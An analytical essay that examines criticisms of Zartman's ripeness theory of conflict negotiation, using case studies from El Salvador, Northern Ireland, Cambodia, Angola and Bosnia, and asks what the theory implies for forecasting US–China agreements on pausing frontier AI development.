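# Criticisms of ripeness theory and what they mean for forecasting AI treaties

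## What ripeness theory says and why it matters to an AI pause

Ripeness theory tries to explain when the parties to a conflict begin to negotiate seriously. The political scientist I. William Zartman has worked on it since the early 1980s, and he reduced it to six propositions in *Ripeness* (2000), a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on conflict resolution after the Cold War. In his view, even a good plan for a settlement may go unused for years, because the parties take one up only when they find themselves in a painful deadlock and believe that talks could get them out of it. Diplomats had long called conflicts ripe or unripe, often to explain why nobody should try to mediate yet, and Zartman wanted to give the word a definite meaning.

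Most of the conflicts he and others have studied this way are wars, in places such as Zimbabwe, Angola, Mozambique and Cyprus. A similar question of timing now applies to international agreements on artificial intelligence. If one country, or its leading companies, paused development of the most capable AI systems, the pause might remove the pressure that brings governments to negotiate, or it might give them the time and trust to do so.

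Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, makes the case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it believes it can still catch up. He estimates the American lead at eight months and would extend it to eighteen or twenty-four by tightening export controls on chips. He expects that China would come to see talks as in its own interest if the gap were wide and growing. By that reasoning, an American pause would weaken China's incentive to negotiate, because it would narrow the gap.

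The argument that a pause would provide needed time starts from how fast AI is advancing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a group of researchers who want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" say that slower development would also give governments more time to work out policy. A pause might also build trust, since a side that holds back gives some evidence that its offer of mutual limits is sincere.

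### Stalemate, pain and a way out

Zartman's central term is the mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that neither side can escape by escalating and that hurts both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. Both conditions matter because a side that still expects to win by trying harder is not in a stalemate, and a deadlock that causes little pain can last indefinitely.

Zartman holds that a hurting stalemate exists once the parties' leaders believe they are stuck, even if the evidence is flimsy, and not before, however clear the evidence looks to an outsider. Facts such as casualties and costs make that belief more likely, and a mediator can point to them, but they cannot replace it.

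A ripe moment also requires a way out. Each party must sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one too, though they don't need a particular solution in mind. Without that, pain gives them a reason to end the conflict, but they see no way to do it.

A hurting stalemate can exist without a catastrophe, but Zartman considers the combination the best case for talks. A disaster that is approaching, has just happened or has narrowly been avoided can act as a deadline or a lesson, because it shows the parties that things could soon become much worse. Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau and the catastrophe to a precipice. The pain does not have to come from heavy fighting. He notes that both sides in South Africa negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of casualties at the time. That version is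 the closest to AI, where much of the harm that might lead governments to negotiate has yet to happen.

The link between pain and talks is a cost-benefit calculation. A party picks the course it prefers among those open to it, and as the present course becomes more painful, alternatives that it used to dismiss start to look better. Zartman also puts this in the language of game theory, as a change in the parties' eyes from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. Take two sides that can each fight on or yield. In both games a side does best if it fights on while the other yields, and second best if both compromise. The difference lies at the bottom of the ranking:

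| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It fights on, the other yields | Best | Best |
| Both compromise | Second | Second |
| Both fight on | Third | Worst |
| It yields, the other fights on | Worst | Third |

In the prisoner's dilemma, fighting on is the better choice whatever the opponent does. In chicken, the pain of the stalemate has made mutual fighting the worst result, so a side that expects its opponent to fight on would rather yield. Each side still hopes the other will yield first, which may help explain why some hurting stalemates drag on without talks.

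### The six propositions and their limits

In plain words, Zartman's propositions are these:

1. Ripeness is necessary for negotiations to begin, with or without a mediator, but it does not guarantee that they will.
2. A conflict is ripe when both parties perceive a hurting stalemate and perceive the possibility of a negotiated way out. (This is the definition.)
3. A hurting stalemate has objective and subjective elements, and only the subjective ones are needed for it to exist.
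4. Ripeness is present where researchers find the parties expressing pain, impasse and an inability to bear further escalation, along with related evidence such as casualties or costs, and where the parties also express a sense of a way out.
5. Once a conflict is ripe, a mediator can turn the moment into negotiations. Where only the objective conditions exist, a mediator can bring the parties to feel how much the stalemate hurts.
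6. For talks to continue to a successful end, the parties must perceive a mutually enticing opportunity, which again is necessary and not sufficient.

An earlier version of the definition had a third element, a valid spokesman for each side. Zartman dropped it because it concerns the parties' structure rather than their perceptions, though he still thinks productive talks need leaders who can get their own side to comply.

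According to Zartman, either the parties or a mediator who persuades them must seize a ripe moment, and many such moments pass unused. Some last a long time and others are brief. The theory can help people check whether the necessary elements of ripeness are present, but not forecast when a conflict will become ripe. Zartman considers this the best that social science can offer where people are free to choose and to make mistakes. His claim also covers only "serious" negotiations. Governments sometimes talk to gain a rest, to rearm or to satisfy outsiders, and he does not count such talks against the theory, though he admits that they are hard to tell from sincere ones at the outset.

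Ripeness theory's most important limit for forecasting treaties is that ripeness concerns the opening of talks. Pain can push the parties to negotiate, but it does not supply an agreement they will want to keep. For that they need a mutually enticing opportunity, an outcome attractive enough to make them want to settle, and they normally have to construct it during the negotiations. If they fail, Zartman expects the result to be incomplete and unstable, and he gives the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh as an example. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty separately from the chance that they will start talks.

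Zartman would like attraction to replace pain at the start of talks as well, but he found few examples, though he mentions the Madrid talks on the Middle East as a possible one. If talks need a hurting stalemate, then trying to prevent a conflict early is unpromising, and anyone who wants to make a conflict ripe for talks may have to make it worse first. Zartman himself says this brings the ripe moment close to brinkmanship.

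Added pain can also harden a party's will to continue, because holding out becomes proof of its cause. Zartman calls this a resistant reaction. He cites research on the American hostages in Iran suggesting that Tehran would not negotiate as long as it saw Washington as applying pressure. Anyone who uses his theory to recommend maximum pressure has to account for this reaction.

### El Salvador after November 1989

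Zartman quotes at length an account of El Salvador's civil war by Alvaro de Soto, who mediated there for the United Nations. In November 1989 the rebel Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) launched its largest offensive of the war. It entered the main cities, including the capital, but failed to bring down the government.

De Soto thought that both sides learned from the failure. The rebels had hoped for a popular uprising and saw that they could not start one. The political right and the country's elites saw that the army could not protect them, let alone destroy the insurgents. As the fighting died down, the view spread that neither side could win and that continuing the war had become unbearable. De Soto concluded that the conflict was now ripe. In their 2010 handbook for mediators, *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, Zartman and de Soto draw a practical rule from cases like this: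 an attempt to escalate shows only that a party still hopes to win, and the stalemate comes when the attempt fails.

The example fits the theory closely, but De Soto is not a neutral witness. He was describing his own mediation about ten years later, in Zartman's vocabulary. He also reports that the FMLN had been reviewing its strategy since 1988 and was already coming to doubt that time was on its side. The offensive may have confirmed a change of mind that began before it. If so, the date of the ripe moment is less certain than the example suggests.

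### What counts as an AI pause

An AI pause is a temporary halt or limit on the development of the most capable AI systems. One company, one state, or several states together may adopt it, and arguments about pausing go wrong when people confuse these cases. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, satirizes this confusion. A supporter keeps proposing that rivals negotiate a mutual pause, and an opponent keeps replying that it would be foolish to stop alone.

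In a unilateral pause, one company or state stops and its rivals carry on. We can only guess how long the leader could pause before a rival catches up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In Gan's (2026) economic model, presented in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted, because part of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these are left to absorb as the gap closes. This mechanism is plausible, but the twelve-month figure is an assumption Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is not independent evidence of how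 long catching up would take.

In a coordinated pause, several developers or governments slow down together without a treaty. Amodei's plan includes a version of this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants outside evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He is not asking for a halt, and he would keep the restrictions on chips for China. From China's point of view, only the other side would be restraining itself in the second step.

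A treaty-based pause requires a formal agreement between states, and Scher and his co-authors published a full draft of one in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. Members would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Scher and his colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that developers have already reached. Inspectors would track chips, and owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 high-end H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

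The draft also restricts some research because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, roughly threefold each year by the estimate the drafters use. A limit on computation alone would therefore slow progress without pausing it, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also argues. The drafters would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems safe, which the drafters think could take decades. They say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

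Gan points out that countries would go on accumulating chips even during a pause agreed by treaty, so a secret breakout would take less and less time. In his illustrative example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years, and mutual restraint stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, restraint remains worthwhile for 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not a forecast, but they suggest that a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

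A treaty-based pause results from negotiations, so the question of whether a pause would help or hinder them is mostly about unilateral and coordinated pauses that come before any treaty, or early steps that come before a fuller one. The two rival answers rely on different parts of Zartman's definition. McGuire's argument is about the stalemate, because a rival that expects to catch up does not feel stuck. But his policy would hurt mainly China, while Zartman requires both sides to hurt. The argument for time and trust is about the way out, since restraint may persuade a rival that a deal is possible, but it doesn't explain what would make either government want one badly enough. Because a ripe moment needs both a stalemate and a way out, the theory alone does not show which answer is right.

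How far anyone should rely on the theory for such a judgement depends on three criticisms. The first is that the theory is circular, because its users define a ripe moment by the negotiations it is meant to explain. Zartman replies that ripeness can be identified by signs separate from the negotiations. The second is that analysts recognise ripe moments only afterwards, when they already know whether talks began. The third is that outsiders cannot observe leaders' perceptions, on which the theory rests.

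## Conceptual arguments: is the theory circular?

Suppose a mediator brings two warring parties together, the talks succeed, and an analyst explains the success by saying the moment was ripe. If her only evidence of ripeness is that the talks succeeded, she has explained nothing, because "the moment was ripe" then means only that the talks succeeded. Had they failed, she could have called the moment unripe on the evidence of the failure alone. A claim that fits every possible outcome in this way is a tautology, a statement true by definition.

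A fruit grower who called apples ripe only after they had fallen from the tree would have the same problem, because she could not use their ripeness to explain the fall. If she judged ripeness beforehand by colour and firmness, she could use it as an explanation, though she would sometimes be wrong. Some critics doubt that Zartman has supplied comparable signs that a conflict is ripe. Others accept that he has, but doubt that people who use his theory can find those signs or bother to look for them.

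### What the critics object to

The most detailed statement of the charge comes from the political scientists Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003), in *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*. They argue that scholars and diplomats have mostly applied ripeness in retrospect, concluding that the moment was ripe if mediation worked and that the mediator got the timing wrong if it failed. This makes ripeness hard to distinguish from the parties' consent to mediation, or from the mediation's success. They quote Jeffrey Rubin (1991): "a ripe moment exists, by definition, when efforts at de-escalation are successful!" Rubin's version is the most damaging because if ripeness means success, no evidence could count for or against the claim that ripeness causes success.

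Stephen Stedman, who studied the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, used the concept of ripeness himself and wanted to keep it. He thought a more rigorous definition could fix its circularity, but that without one it was no more than a tautology. Schrodt and colleagues also quote this criticism. Stedman compared the concept with US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's test for pornography, "I know it when I see it." Someone may recognise ripe moments quite reliably on that basis, but nobody else can check the judgement.

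Roy Licklider, another scholar of how civil wars end, saw a measurement problem. He found the hurting stalemate "deceptively hard to work with" and difficult to turn into a measurable variable without tautology. Even with a sound definition, a researcher may be studying a war from the 1960s whose leaders left no record of their thinking. She will be tempted to treat the date they agreed to talk as evidence that the stalemate had become too painful to continue.

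Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, quotes Licklider's complaint and tries to answer it. She defines a military stalemate as one in which neither side can make noteworthy advances because of the other's strength, and neither expects this to improve soon. Her definition does not mention negotiations, so a researcher could apply it to a war without knowing how the war ended. She treats the stalemate as a testable hypothesis in this article, although Zartman lists her among the critics who allege tautology.

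Barbara Walter's main objection is about what happens after talks begin. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), she argues that negotiations often fail even when conditions were ripe, because the two sides cannot guarantee each other's safety once they disarm. Of the negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992, 62 percent produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of those bargains. She counts Zartman among the scholars who tend to assume that a settlement is likely once conditions favour talks, but in his 2000 chapter he claims only that ripeness is needed for talks to open. Her finding still matters to the dispute about circularity, because an analyst who takes every failed peace as proof of an unripe moment will misclassify wars in which both sides wanted to settle but nobody would guarantee the terms.

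Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, asked more broadly whether the notion of ripeness helps anyone explain or plan intervention by third parties. She compared the versions of Zartman, Stedman and the American diplomat Richard Haass, found the notion problematic in all three, and proposed "willingness" in its place. Zartman objects that willingness repeats the perceptual part of his concept and leaves out the cause, which is the hurting stalemate. His objection has some merit, because "they negotiated because they were willing to" is closer to circular than "they negotiated because they were stuck and in pain." Kleiboer's substitute would be an improvement only if researchers separately established what makes parties willing.

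### Zartman's reply

Zartman answers that the definition of ripeness does not include its results, and that researchers can identify its features without looking at whether negotiations or a settlement followed. He says critics who call the concept tautological confuse ripeness with final results.

This is a correct reading of his own definition. Leaders could hold both of the beliefs it requires and never negotiate. For example, a president might record both beliefs in a diary and lose office the following week. A historian who found the diary could call the moment ripe even though no talks took place.

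The reply does not work for every definition of ripeness. Haass described ripeness as a set of circumstances conducive to negotiated progress, which defines the cause by its effect. James Goodby proposed that a conflict is ripe when small outside efforts can produce large changes, but a mediator may only be able to find that out by making the effort. Zartman notes that nobody has yet developed firm indicators for Goodby's condition. He also complains that Haass's restatement loses the distinction between ripeness and resolution, though others make a similar charge against Zartman himself.

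He also does not always keep to his own standard. In the same chapter he writes that research would be needed to learn why Bosnia was not ripe in the summer of 1994 and why it was ripe in November 1995, when mediators reached an agreement. He has decided whether Bosnia was ripe before the research begins, and his verdicts match the outcomes. Someone applying his definition strictly would ask whether Bosnia was ripe on each date and accept the answer even if it was surprising.

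Zartman concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will appear. Parties under pressure normally try to break out of a deadlock before they give in, and he says that only tautological definitions indicate when they will switch. He also suggests that some cultures are especially prone to resistant reactions, treating pain as a reason to fight on, but he knows of no non-tautological way to identify them. These concessions do not undo his reply, since a condition can be identifiable without being predictable, just as a doctor can diagnose flu without knowing who will catch it next winter. But anyone using the theory must observe ripeness while it exists. Schrodt and colleagues argue that this requires specifying and measuring its components, which they attempt with counts of reported events.

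### What would count against the theory

The claim that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations rules out one combination of events and permits the other three:

| | Serious talks begin | No serious talks begin |
|---|---|---|
| **Ripe** | Fits the theory: someone seized the moment | Fits the theory: nobody seized the moment |
| **Not ripe** | Refutes the theory | Fits the theory: a necessary element was missing |

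Only cases in the bottom-left cell, where serious negotiations began without ripeness, would contradict Zartman's theory. Painful deadlocks that led to no talks don't count against it, because he never said that ripeness was sufficient. Quiet conflicts without talks are also consistent with it. To test the theory, a researcher has to start from serious negotiations and ask whether any of them began without ripeness. Because counterexamples are possible, the theory is not a tautology as written, but its defenders have several ways to avoid classifying any case as one.

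The word "serious" is one source of possible circularity. Zartman reasonably excludes talks that a party holds only to rest or rearm, but this exclusion also lets a defender move an awkward case out of the bottom-left cell by declaring that the parties were not serious. Zartman admits that true and false motives may be inseparable at the outset, even in the negotiators' own minds, and the outset is what he wants to explain. He replies that many theories distinguish a real event from one that only looks like it. That is true, but the distinction needs a test that people can apply. He adds that talks begun for other purposes may need a sense of ripeness before they turn into a search for a settlement. On that view, serious negotiation can begin with a change of motive during existing talks, and an outsider may be unable to date it.

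Walter offers a better test. She counted talks as being in good faith when the parties took steps that had a downside for them, such as accepting supervision, publicly announcing important concessions, discussing the details of a transfer of power or staying in long negotiations. None of these signs involves pain or deadlock, so talks that pass her test could count against Zartman. But most of them appear only after talks have gone on for a while, so they are less useful for forecasting at the start of talks. Walter also left out talks in which one side had essentially won the war, so her definition of a negotiation already assumes some balance of power.

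The rule about perception gives a defender another way to avoid refutation. If a stalemate exists whenever the parties believe in one, however flimsy the evidence, then the absence of a visible stalemate never proves that a conflict was unripe, because the defender can always say that the leaders must have felt stuck. In his work on Zimbabwe, Stedman holds that only some of the parties need to perceive the stalemate and that their foreign patrons may perceive it for them. This makes the theory even harder to refute, since the defender has more people among whom to find one who perceived a stalemate.

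Walter's figures suggest that the theory may depend on this rule in many cases. Among 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, she found good-faith talks in 17 but a military stalemate in only five. By her coding, then, at least 12 of the 17 wars with talks had no military stalemate. If Zartman meant military stalemate, those wars would be counterexamples to his theory. He can answer that their leaders still felt trapped, or that something other than the fighting hurt them, as in South Africa, where both sides feared a catastrophe. He may be right about many of them, but he would need to show it from what those leaders said and wrote. If his only evidence is that they negotiated, his argument is circular, as his critics say.

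Serious talks and the perceived way out also overlap, though less obviously. Zartman treats serious negotiation as a sincere search for a joint outcome. People rarely search sincerely for something they consider impossible, so parties in serious talks almost certainly believe that a settlement may exist. The claim that they must perceive a way out is therefore close to true by definition. The claim that they must be in a hurting stalemate is not, because two governments could seek an agreement in good faith while both were comfortable and neither was stuck. Nearly all of the theory's testable content is in this claim about pain and deadlock, which is also the part people cite when they recommend pressure on a rival.

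Madrid, Zartman's own example of attraction at the start of talks, may be an exception to his theory. If ripeness requires a hurting stalemate, Madrid belongs in the bottom-left cell. Zartman appears instead to treat such occasions as another kind of ripe moment, which arises from a tiring deadlock rather than a painful one. His definition allows this, because it says that a conflict is ripe if the parties perceive a hurting stalemate and a way out, but not that it is ripe only then. But if either pain or attraction can make a conflict ripe, only a serious negotiation that nobody had any reason to enter could refute the theory, and hardly anyone expects to find one.

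### How little a necessary condition forecasts

Suppose now that Zartman is right and that analysts apply his definition honestly. A forecaster still learns less from it than she might hope. Let R stand for ripeness and N for the start of serious negotiations, both within a fixed period such as the next two years. The chance of serious negotiations is the sum of two routes, one through ripeness and one without it:

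P(N) = P(N|R) × P(R) + P(N|not R) × P(not R)

Here P(N|R) is the probability that serious talks begin if the conflict is ripe. If ripeness is necessary, talks cannot begin without it, so P(N|not R) is zero and the second route disappears:

P(N) = P(N|R) × P(R)

Since P(N|R) cannot be greater than 1, the theory caps P(N) at P(R). If the forecaster puts the chance of ripeness at 0.2, the chance of serious talks is between 0 and 0.2. It is 0.1 if the parties would seize half of all ripe moments and 0.02 if they would seize one in ten. Zartman does not say how often parties seize ripe moments, so the theory does not help the forecaster choose a number within that range.

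The ceiling is useful when ripeness looks unlikely, but at a P(R) of 0.8 it excludes very little. It can also reveal inconsistent forecasts. Someone who gives serious US–China talks a 40 percent chance and ripeness a 20 percent chance has to change one of the numbers or give up the claim that ripeness is necessary.

Dropping the claim that ripeness is strictly necessary would be a modest change. If serious talks begin in 5 percent of unripe cases, perhaps because an attractive offer appears, the ceiling in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.24. *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (Pruitt 2005) recasts the theory in a similar way, replacing necessary states with variables. A forecaster who allows for exceptions loses little precision and no longer has to explain away every case that doesn't fit the theory.

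The formula also shows why the theory cannot settle the argument about pausing AI. Suppose a pause by the United States would lower the chance of ripeness from 0.3 to 0.2, as McGuire's reasoning about pressure might suggest. Officials would use the extra time to prepare, which would raise their chance of seizing a ripe moment from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of serious talks would then be 0.16 with the pause and 0.12 without it. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result. Zartman's propositions do not rule out that a pause could make ripeness less likely and serious talks more likely.

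If an analyst infers ripeness from the fact that talks began, R and N become the same event. P(R) then equals P(N), and the ceiling means only that the chance of talks is no greater than itself. Rubin's form of the charge, that ripeness simply means success, therefore applies to a misuse of Zartman's definition, not to the definition itself. Licklider's form still applies because, although the definition is independent of the outcome, the people who use it often have no independent evidence of what leaders perceived or whether they were sincere, and can fill both gaps from the outcome without noticing. An analyst can guard against this by writing down, before anyone knows the result, which statements or actions would show that each side feels stuck and which would show that it is negotiating in earnest.

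## Case studies: are ripe moments recognised only afterwards?

Zartman conceded in his 1989 book on African conflicts that, even with a clear definition, a ripe moment "may be recognized only after it has passed" (quoted in Amer 2007, *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict*).

Most of the evidence for ripeness theory comes from histories of single conflicts, written by people who knew how those conflicts ended. Knowing the outcome can bias which conflicts researchers choose. They tend to study wars that ended in well-known agreements, so they see few of the deadlocks that lasted decades or ended in victory for one side. It can also bias when they date the stalemate. An analyst who knows that talks began in May will look for a stalemate in April and will probably find one, because most long wars produce setbacks and weary remarks every year.

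A study of only those wars in which talks took place can still test whether ripeness is necessary, as long as it includes talks that failed as well as those that succeeded. But a forecaster also needs to know how likely talks are once a stalemate exists, and she cannot estimate that from a collection of successes.

### Northern Ireland

Dating the ripe moment is especially hard in Northern Ireland because the deadlock lasted so long. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought British rule from around 1970 and called a ceasefire in August 1994. Its political wing, Sinn Féin, then took part in the talks that led to the Good Friday Agreement of 1998.

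O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved*, finds Zartman's six propositions inadequate because both the theory and the information needed to apply it are subjective. He dates the military stalemate in Northern Ireland to the early 1970s. If he is right, the start of the stalemate cannot explain why a successful peace process began some twenty years later. Jonathan Tonge, Peter Shirlow and James McAuley argue that the substance of the 1998 agreement was also available from the early 1970s, so the parties had a possible way out for just as long.

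Zartman can answer that a military stalemate becomes a hurting one only when leaders feel it. O'Kane replies that people in the middle of a war have poor information and interpret it in widely different ways, so he doubts that anyone could find the evidence to establish a ripe moment. In his view, analysts can apply the theory only once they know the outcome, so they cannot use it to predict. He would rather have mediators keep seeking movement from every party, in the hope of a breakthrough, than wait for a moment they cannot identify.

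Connolly and Doyle (2015), in *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence*, tried to meet this objection. They assessed how ripe the conflict was before each of its three agreements, in 1973, 1985 and 1998, and aimed to use only what observers could have known at the time. They rated each party separately and by degree, asking whether its leaders saw a hurting stalemate and a way out, accepted the other parties as negotiators, believed their opponents felt the same, and could keep their own supporters behind them.

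| Party | When it became ripe, according to Connolly and Doyle |
|---|---|
| Social Democratic and Labour Party (moderate nationalists) | By 1973 |
| Irish government | Ready to settle with moderates in 1973, but open to including Sinn Féin only from 1989–94 |
| Sinn Féin | Not before 1990, and not strongly until 1992 |
| British government | Saw a military stalemate by the late 1980s, but became ripe only in the mid-1990s |
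| Ulster Unionists | Never, though a slim majority chose to take part in 1998 |

Much of the evidence for Sinn Féin's change was public. The party began to admit that it was losing support because of IRA operations that killed civilians. Its members argued openly that republicans could not on their own force a British withdrawal. In 1992 it adopted a policy that accepted the Irish government as legitimate, and its newspaper gradually stopped using a hostile name for the Irish state. A careful reader could have noticed all this before the ceasefire, so O'Kane is probably too pessimistic about what outsiders can learn during a conflict.

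Hindsight still affects the study in other ways. Connolly and Doyle picked their three dates because governments signed agreements then. If they had rated every year from 1970 to 1998, they could have checked whether ripeness also rose in years when no agreement followed. They also cite memoirs and histories published years after the events, despite their own rule.

Connolly and Doyle's most important judgement concerns which parties could block a deal. Most unionists were unripe in 1973 and could bring an agreement down, so the moment was unripe. They were still unripe in 1998, but the moment was ripe without them because they had lost most of their power to block a deal. Connolly and Doyle point out that observers could already see at the time that unionists had failed to overturn the 1985 agreement, which is a reasonable defence against the charge of hindsight. But a forecaster in 1993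 would have had to judge how much blocking power unionists still had, and an error would have reversed her conclusion.

Connolly and Doyle argue that the 1973 agreement collapsed within six months because the conflict was not ripe. This explanation also causes a problem for Zartman, which they do not discuss. Unionist leaders had entered talks with the Irish government and moderate nationalists for the first time, and had reached a deal. If those talks were serious, they began in an unripe conflict, which Zartman's theory rules out. He could reply that the few unionist leaders who negotiated did feel trapped, or that talks without the IRA were not talks between the warring sides. Without such a reply, Northern Ireland suggests that ripeness is better at explaining why an agreement survives than why talks open, which is the reverse of what he claims.

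### Cambodia

The difficulty in Cambodia was that several conflicts overlapped. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge government. The new government in Phnom Penh, which Vietnam and the Soviet Union supported, then fought a coalition of the Khmer Rouge and two smaller groups. China and the United States backed the coalition, and Vietnam's neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations also opposed the invasion.

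Amer asked whether three terms from Zartman's writings ("hurting stalemate", "ripe moment" and "ripe for resolution") helped to explain the 1991 settlement. He applied them separately to the Cambodian factions, the states of the region and the great powers.

After Vietnam withdrew its last troops in September 1989, neither Cambodian side could defeat the other. Amer calls this a stalemate but not a hurting one, since neither side faced defeat or found its position unbearable. He finds the closest thing to a hurting stalemate in the summer of 1991, when China and Vietnam were repairing their relations and each faction had reason to fear losing its patron. After being deadlocked for the first five months of that year, the factions agreed between late June and September to stop taking foreign military aid, demobilise 70 percent of their forces and hold elections. They signed the Paris peace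 agreements in October.

Amer concludes that Zartman's theory may help explain the behaviour of the Cambodian factions, but not that of the regional states or the great powers, and therefore not the settlement as a whole. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had agreed on a framework for peace in August 1990. Amer attributes this to their improving relations and their wish to get Cambodia off the agenda, not to a stalemate that was hurting them.

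Even the partial success is doubtful. Amer uses the negotiations and agreements of June–September 1991 to date the factions' fear of losing support to those same months. This is the circular reasoning that Zartman's critics complain of, and it appears even though Amer's study is careful and he has no stake in defending the theory. Remarks by faction leaders in the spring of 1991 about the loss of Chinese or Vietnamese aid would have been better evidence. The factions had also been meeting since late 1987, including at a month-long conference in Paris in 1989. If the conflict became ripe only in 1991, Zartman has to say that more than three years of earlier talks were not serious.

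The great powers' agreement is a more interesting challenge to the theory, because they seem to have negotiated seriously without a hurting stalemate. The strength of the challenge depends on whether the powers were really free of such pain. The Soviet economy was failing by 1990, and Moscow may have found its support for Vietnam hard to bear. Amer infers the powers' motives mainly from the general improvement in their relations, which does not rule out that strain. If he is right about their motives, rival powers can reach an agreement because they want a better relationship, without first being in a hurting stalemate.

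### Angola and Namibia

Supporters of the theory can cite Chester Crocker, a mediator who described his own success in its terms. As the senior US diplomat for Africa from 1981 to 1989, he spent years seeking a deal under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and South African troops would leave Namibia, which would become independent. In his 1992 memoir, which Zartman quotes, Crocker called the second half of 1987 the great turning point, when the situation "ripened".

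Both sides escalated in southern Angola from late 1987. Cuba sent large reinforcements, but the position at the contested town of Cuito Cuanavale did not change, and further battles in the south-west also ended in a draw. Angola, Cuba and South Africa held face-to-face talks in London in early May 1988. As in El Salvador, each side tried to break the deadlock by force, failed, and became more willing to negotiate. Crocker's step-by-step account makes this mechanism believable.

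Crocker places the ripening in the second half of 1987, but also says that the climate was not favourable to talks in December of that year. He saw the change at a meeting at the end of January. The clashes that he thought "confirmed" the stalemate did not end until late June, several weeks after the London talks. If someone had asked him in December 1987 whether the moment was ripe, he might well have said no, even though he later dated the turning point to that half-year.

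It is also unclear whether the stalemate made leaders willing to negotiate or partly resulted from their willingness. Crocker describes it as both the reflection and the cause of political decisions. Leaders who were already inclined to settle may have limited their military aims, which would have helped to produce a draw. Crocker adds that timing is a matter of "feel and instinct". Even if his instincts were excellent, other people cannot apply them to another conflict.

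### When outsiders try to create a stalemate

In these three conflicts the stalemate grew out of the conflict itself, so whatever produced it may also have produced the talks. For example, a faction whose patron loses interest may stop winning and start negotiating for the same reason. The evidence is better where outsiders deliberately apply pressure, because sanctions or bombing start on a known date, which nobody has to infer from later talks, and failed attempts also stay on record. If pain and deadlock lead to negotiations, negotiations should become more likely once the pressure begins.

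The political scientist Alan Kuperman has compared three attempts of this kind from the 1990s, in Bosnia, Rwanda and Kosovo. In the strategy he studies, a powerful mediator drafts a compromise, coerces the stronger side until it accepts, and then threatens to abandon the other side if it holds out for victory. He finds that coercion backfired at some point in all three conflicts and led to more violence against civilians. The danger was greatest when three conditions occurred together:

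- The proposed deal threatened a vital interest of one party.
- That party was able to attack its opponent's civilians.
- The mediator had not deployed enough troops to prevent such attacks.

Bosnia is the most informative case because mediators tried coercion repeatedly within one war. Economic sanctions persuaded the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to support a peace plan by early 1993, but the Bosnian Serbs rejected it. In 1994 the United States helped open the way for military aid to the Muslims and Croats, and NATO gradually increased its bombing of Serb targets. The Bosnian Serbs saw the balance turning against them. In July 1995 they attacked Muslim enclaves they had previously held back from seizing, and murdered about 8,000 men at Srebrenica.

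By September, Muslim and Croat forces held more than half the country. The Bosnian Serb leaders agreed to let Milosevic negotiate for them, and the parties reached a settlement at Dayton, Ohio, in November. Kuperman thinks this attempt worked because the three dangers had lessened. The deal protected each side's most important interest, few exposed enclaves remained, and 60,000 peacekeepers arrived to enforce the settlement.

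Even this success fits Zartman's theory awkwardly. In Kuperman's account, the Muslims and Croats had the military advantage and were neither stuck nor hurting. A senior Croatian official later said that they could have taken Banja Luka, the main Serb city in western Bosnia. The Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegovic, accepted the deal because Washington threatened to stop helping him. Zartman, following the American mediator Richard Holbrooke, argues that there was a hurting stalemate that autumn because the Croat advance could not have lasted. The two scholars disagree about whether the moment was ripe, even though they agree on what happened on the battlefield and how the war ended.

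In Rwanda, donor governments made aid conditional on the Hutu-led government sharing power with its domestic opposition and with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees. The government had offered the rebels 10 percent of the places in a joint army. The accords of August 1993 gave them half of the officer posts and 40 percent of the other ranks. Many Hutu feared that the rebels could now take power whenever they chose, and extremists prepared militias. After the president was assassinated in April 1994, the extremists killed, by Kuperman's estimate, half a million Tutsi in three months. The UN's peacekeepers, about 2,500 of them, were too few and too poorly equipped to stop the killing.

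Other estimates of the dead are higher, and other scholars dispute parts of Kuperman's account. He traces the genocide partly to the terms that mediators imposed, but many other causes contributed. A rebel offensive displaced a million people in February 1993, and Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi killed its Hutu president that October. The extremists who organised the killing also had aims of their own. Coercion did not bring peace in this case, but we can't tell from it how much of the violence coercion caused.

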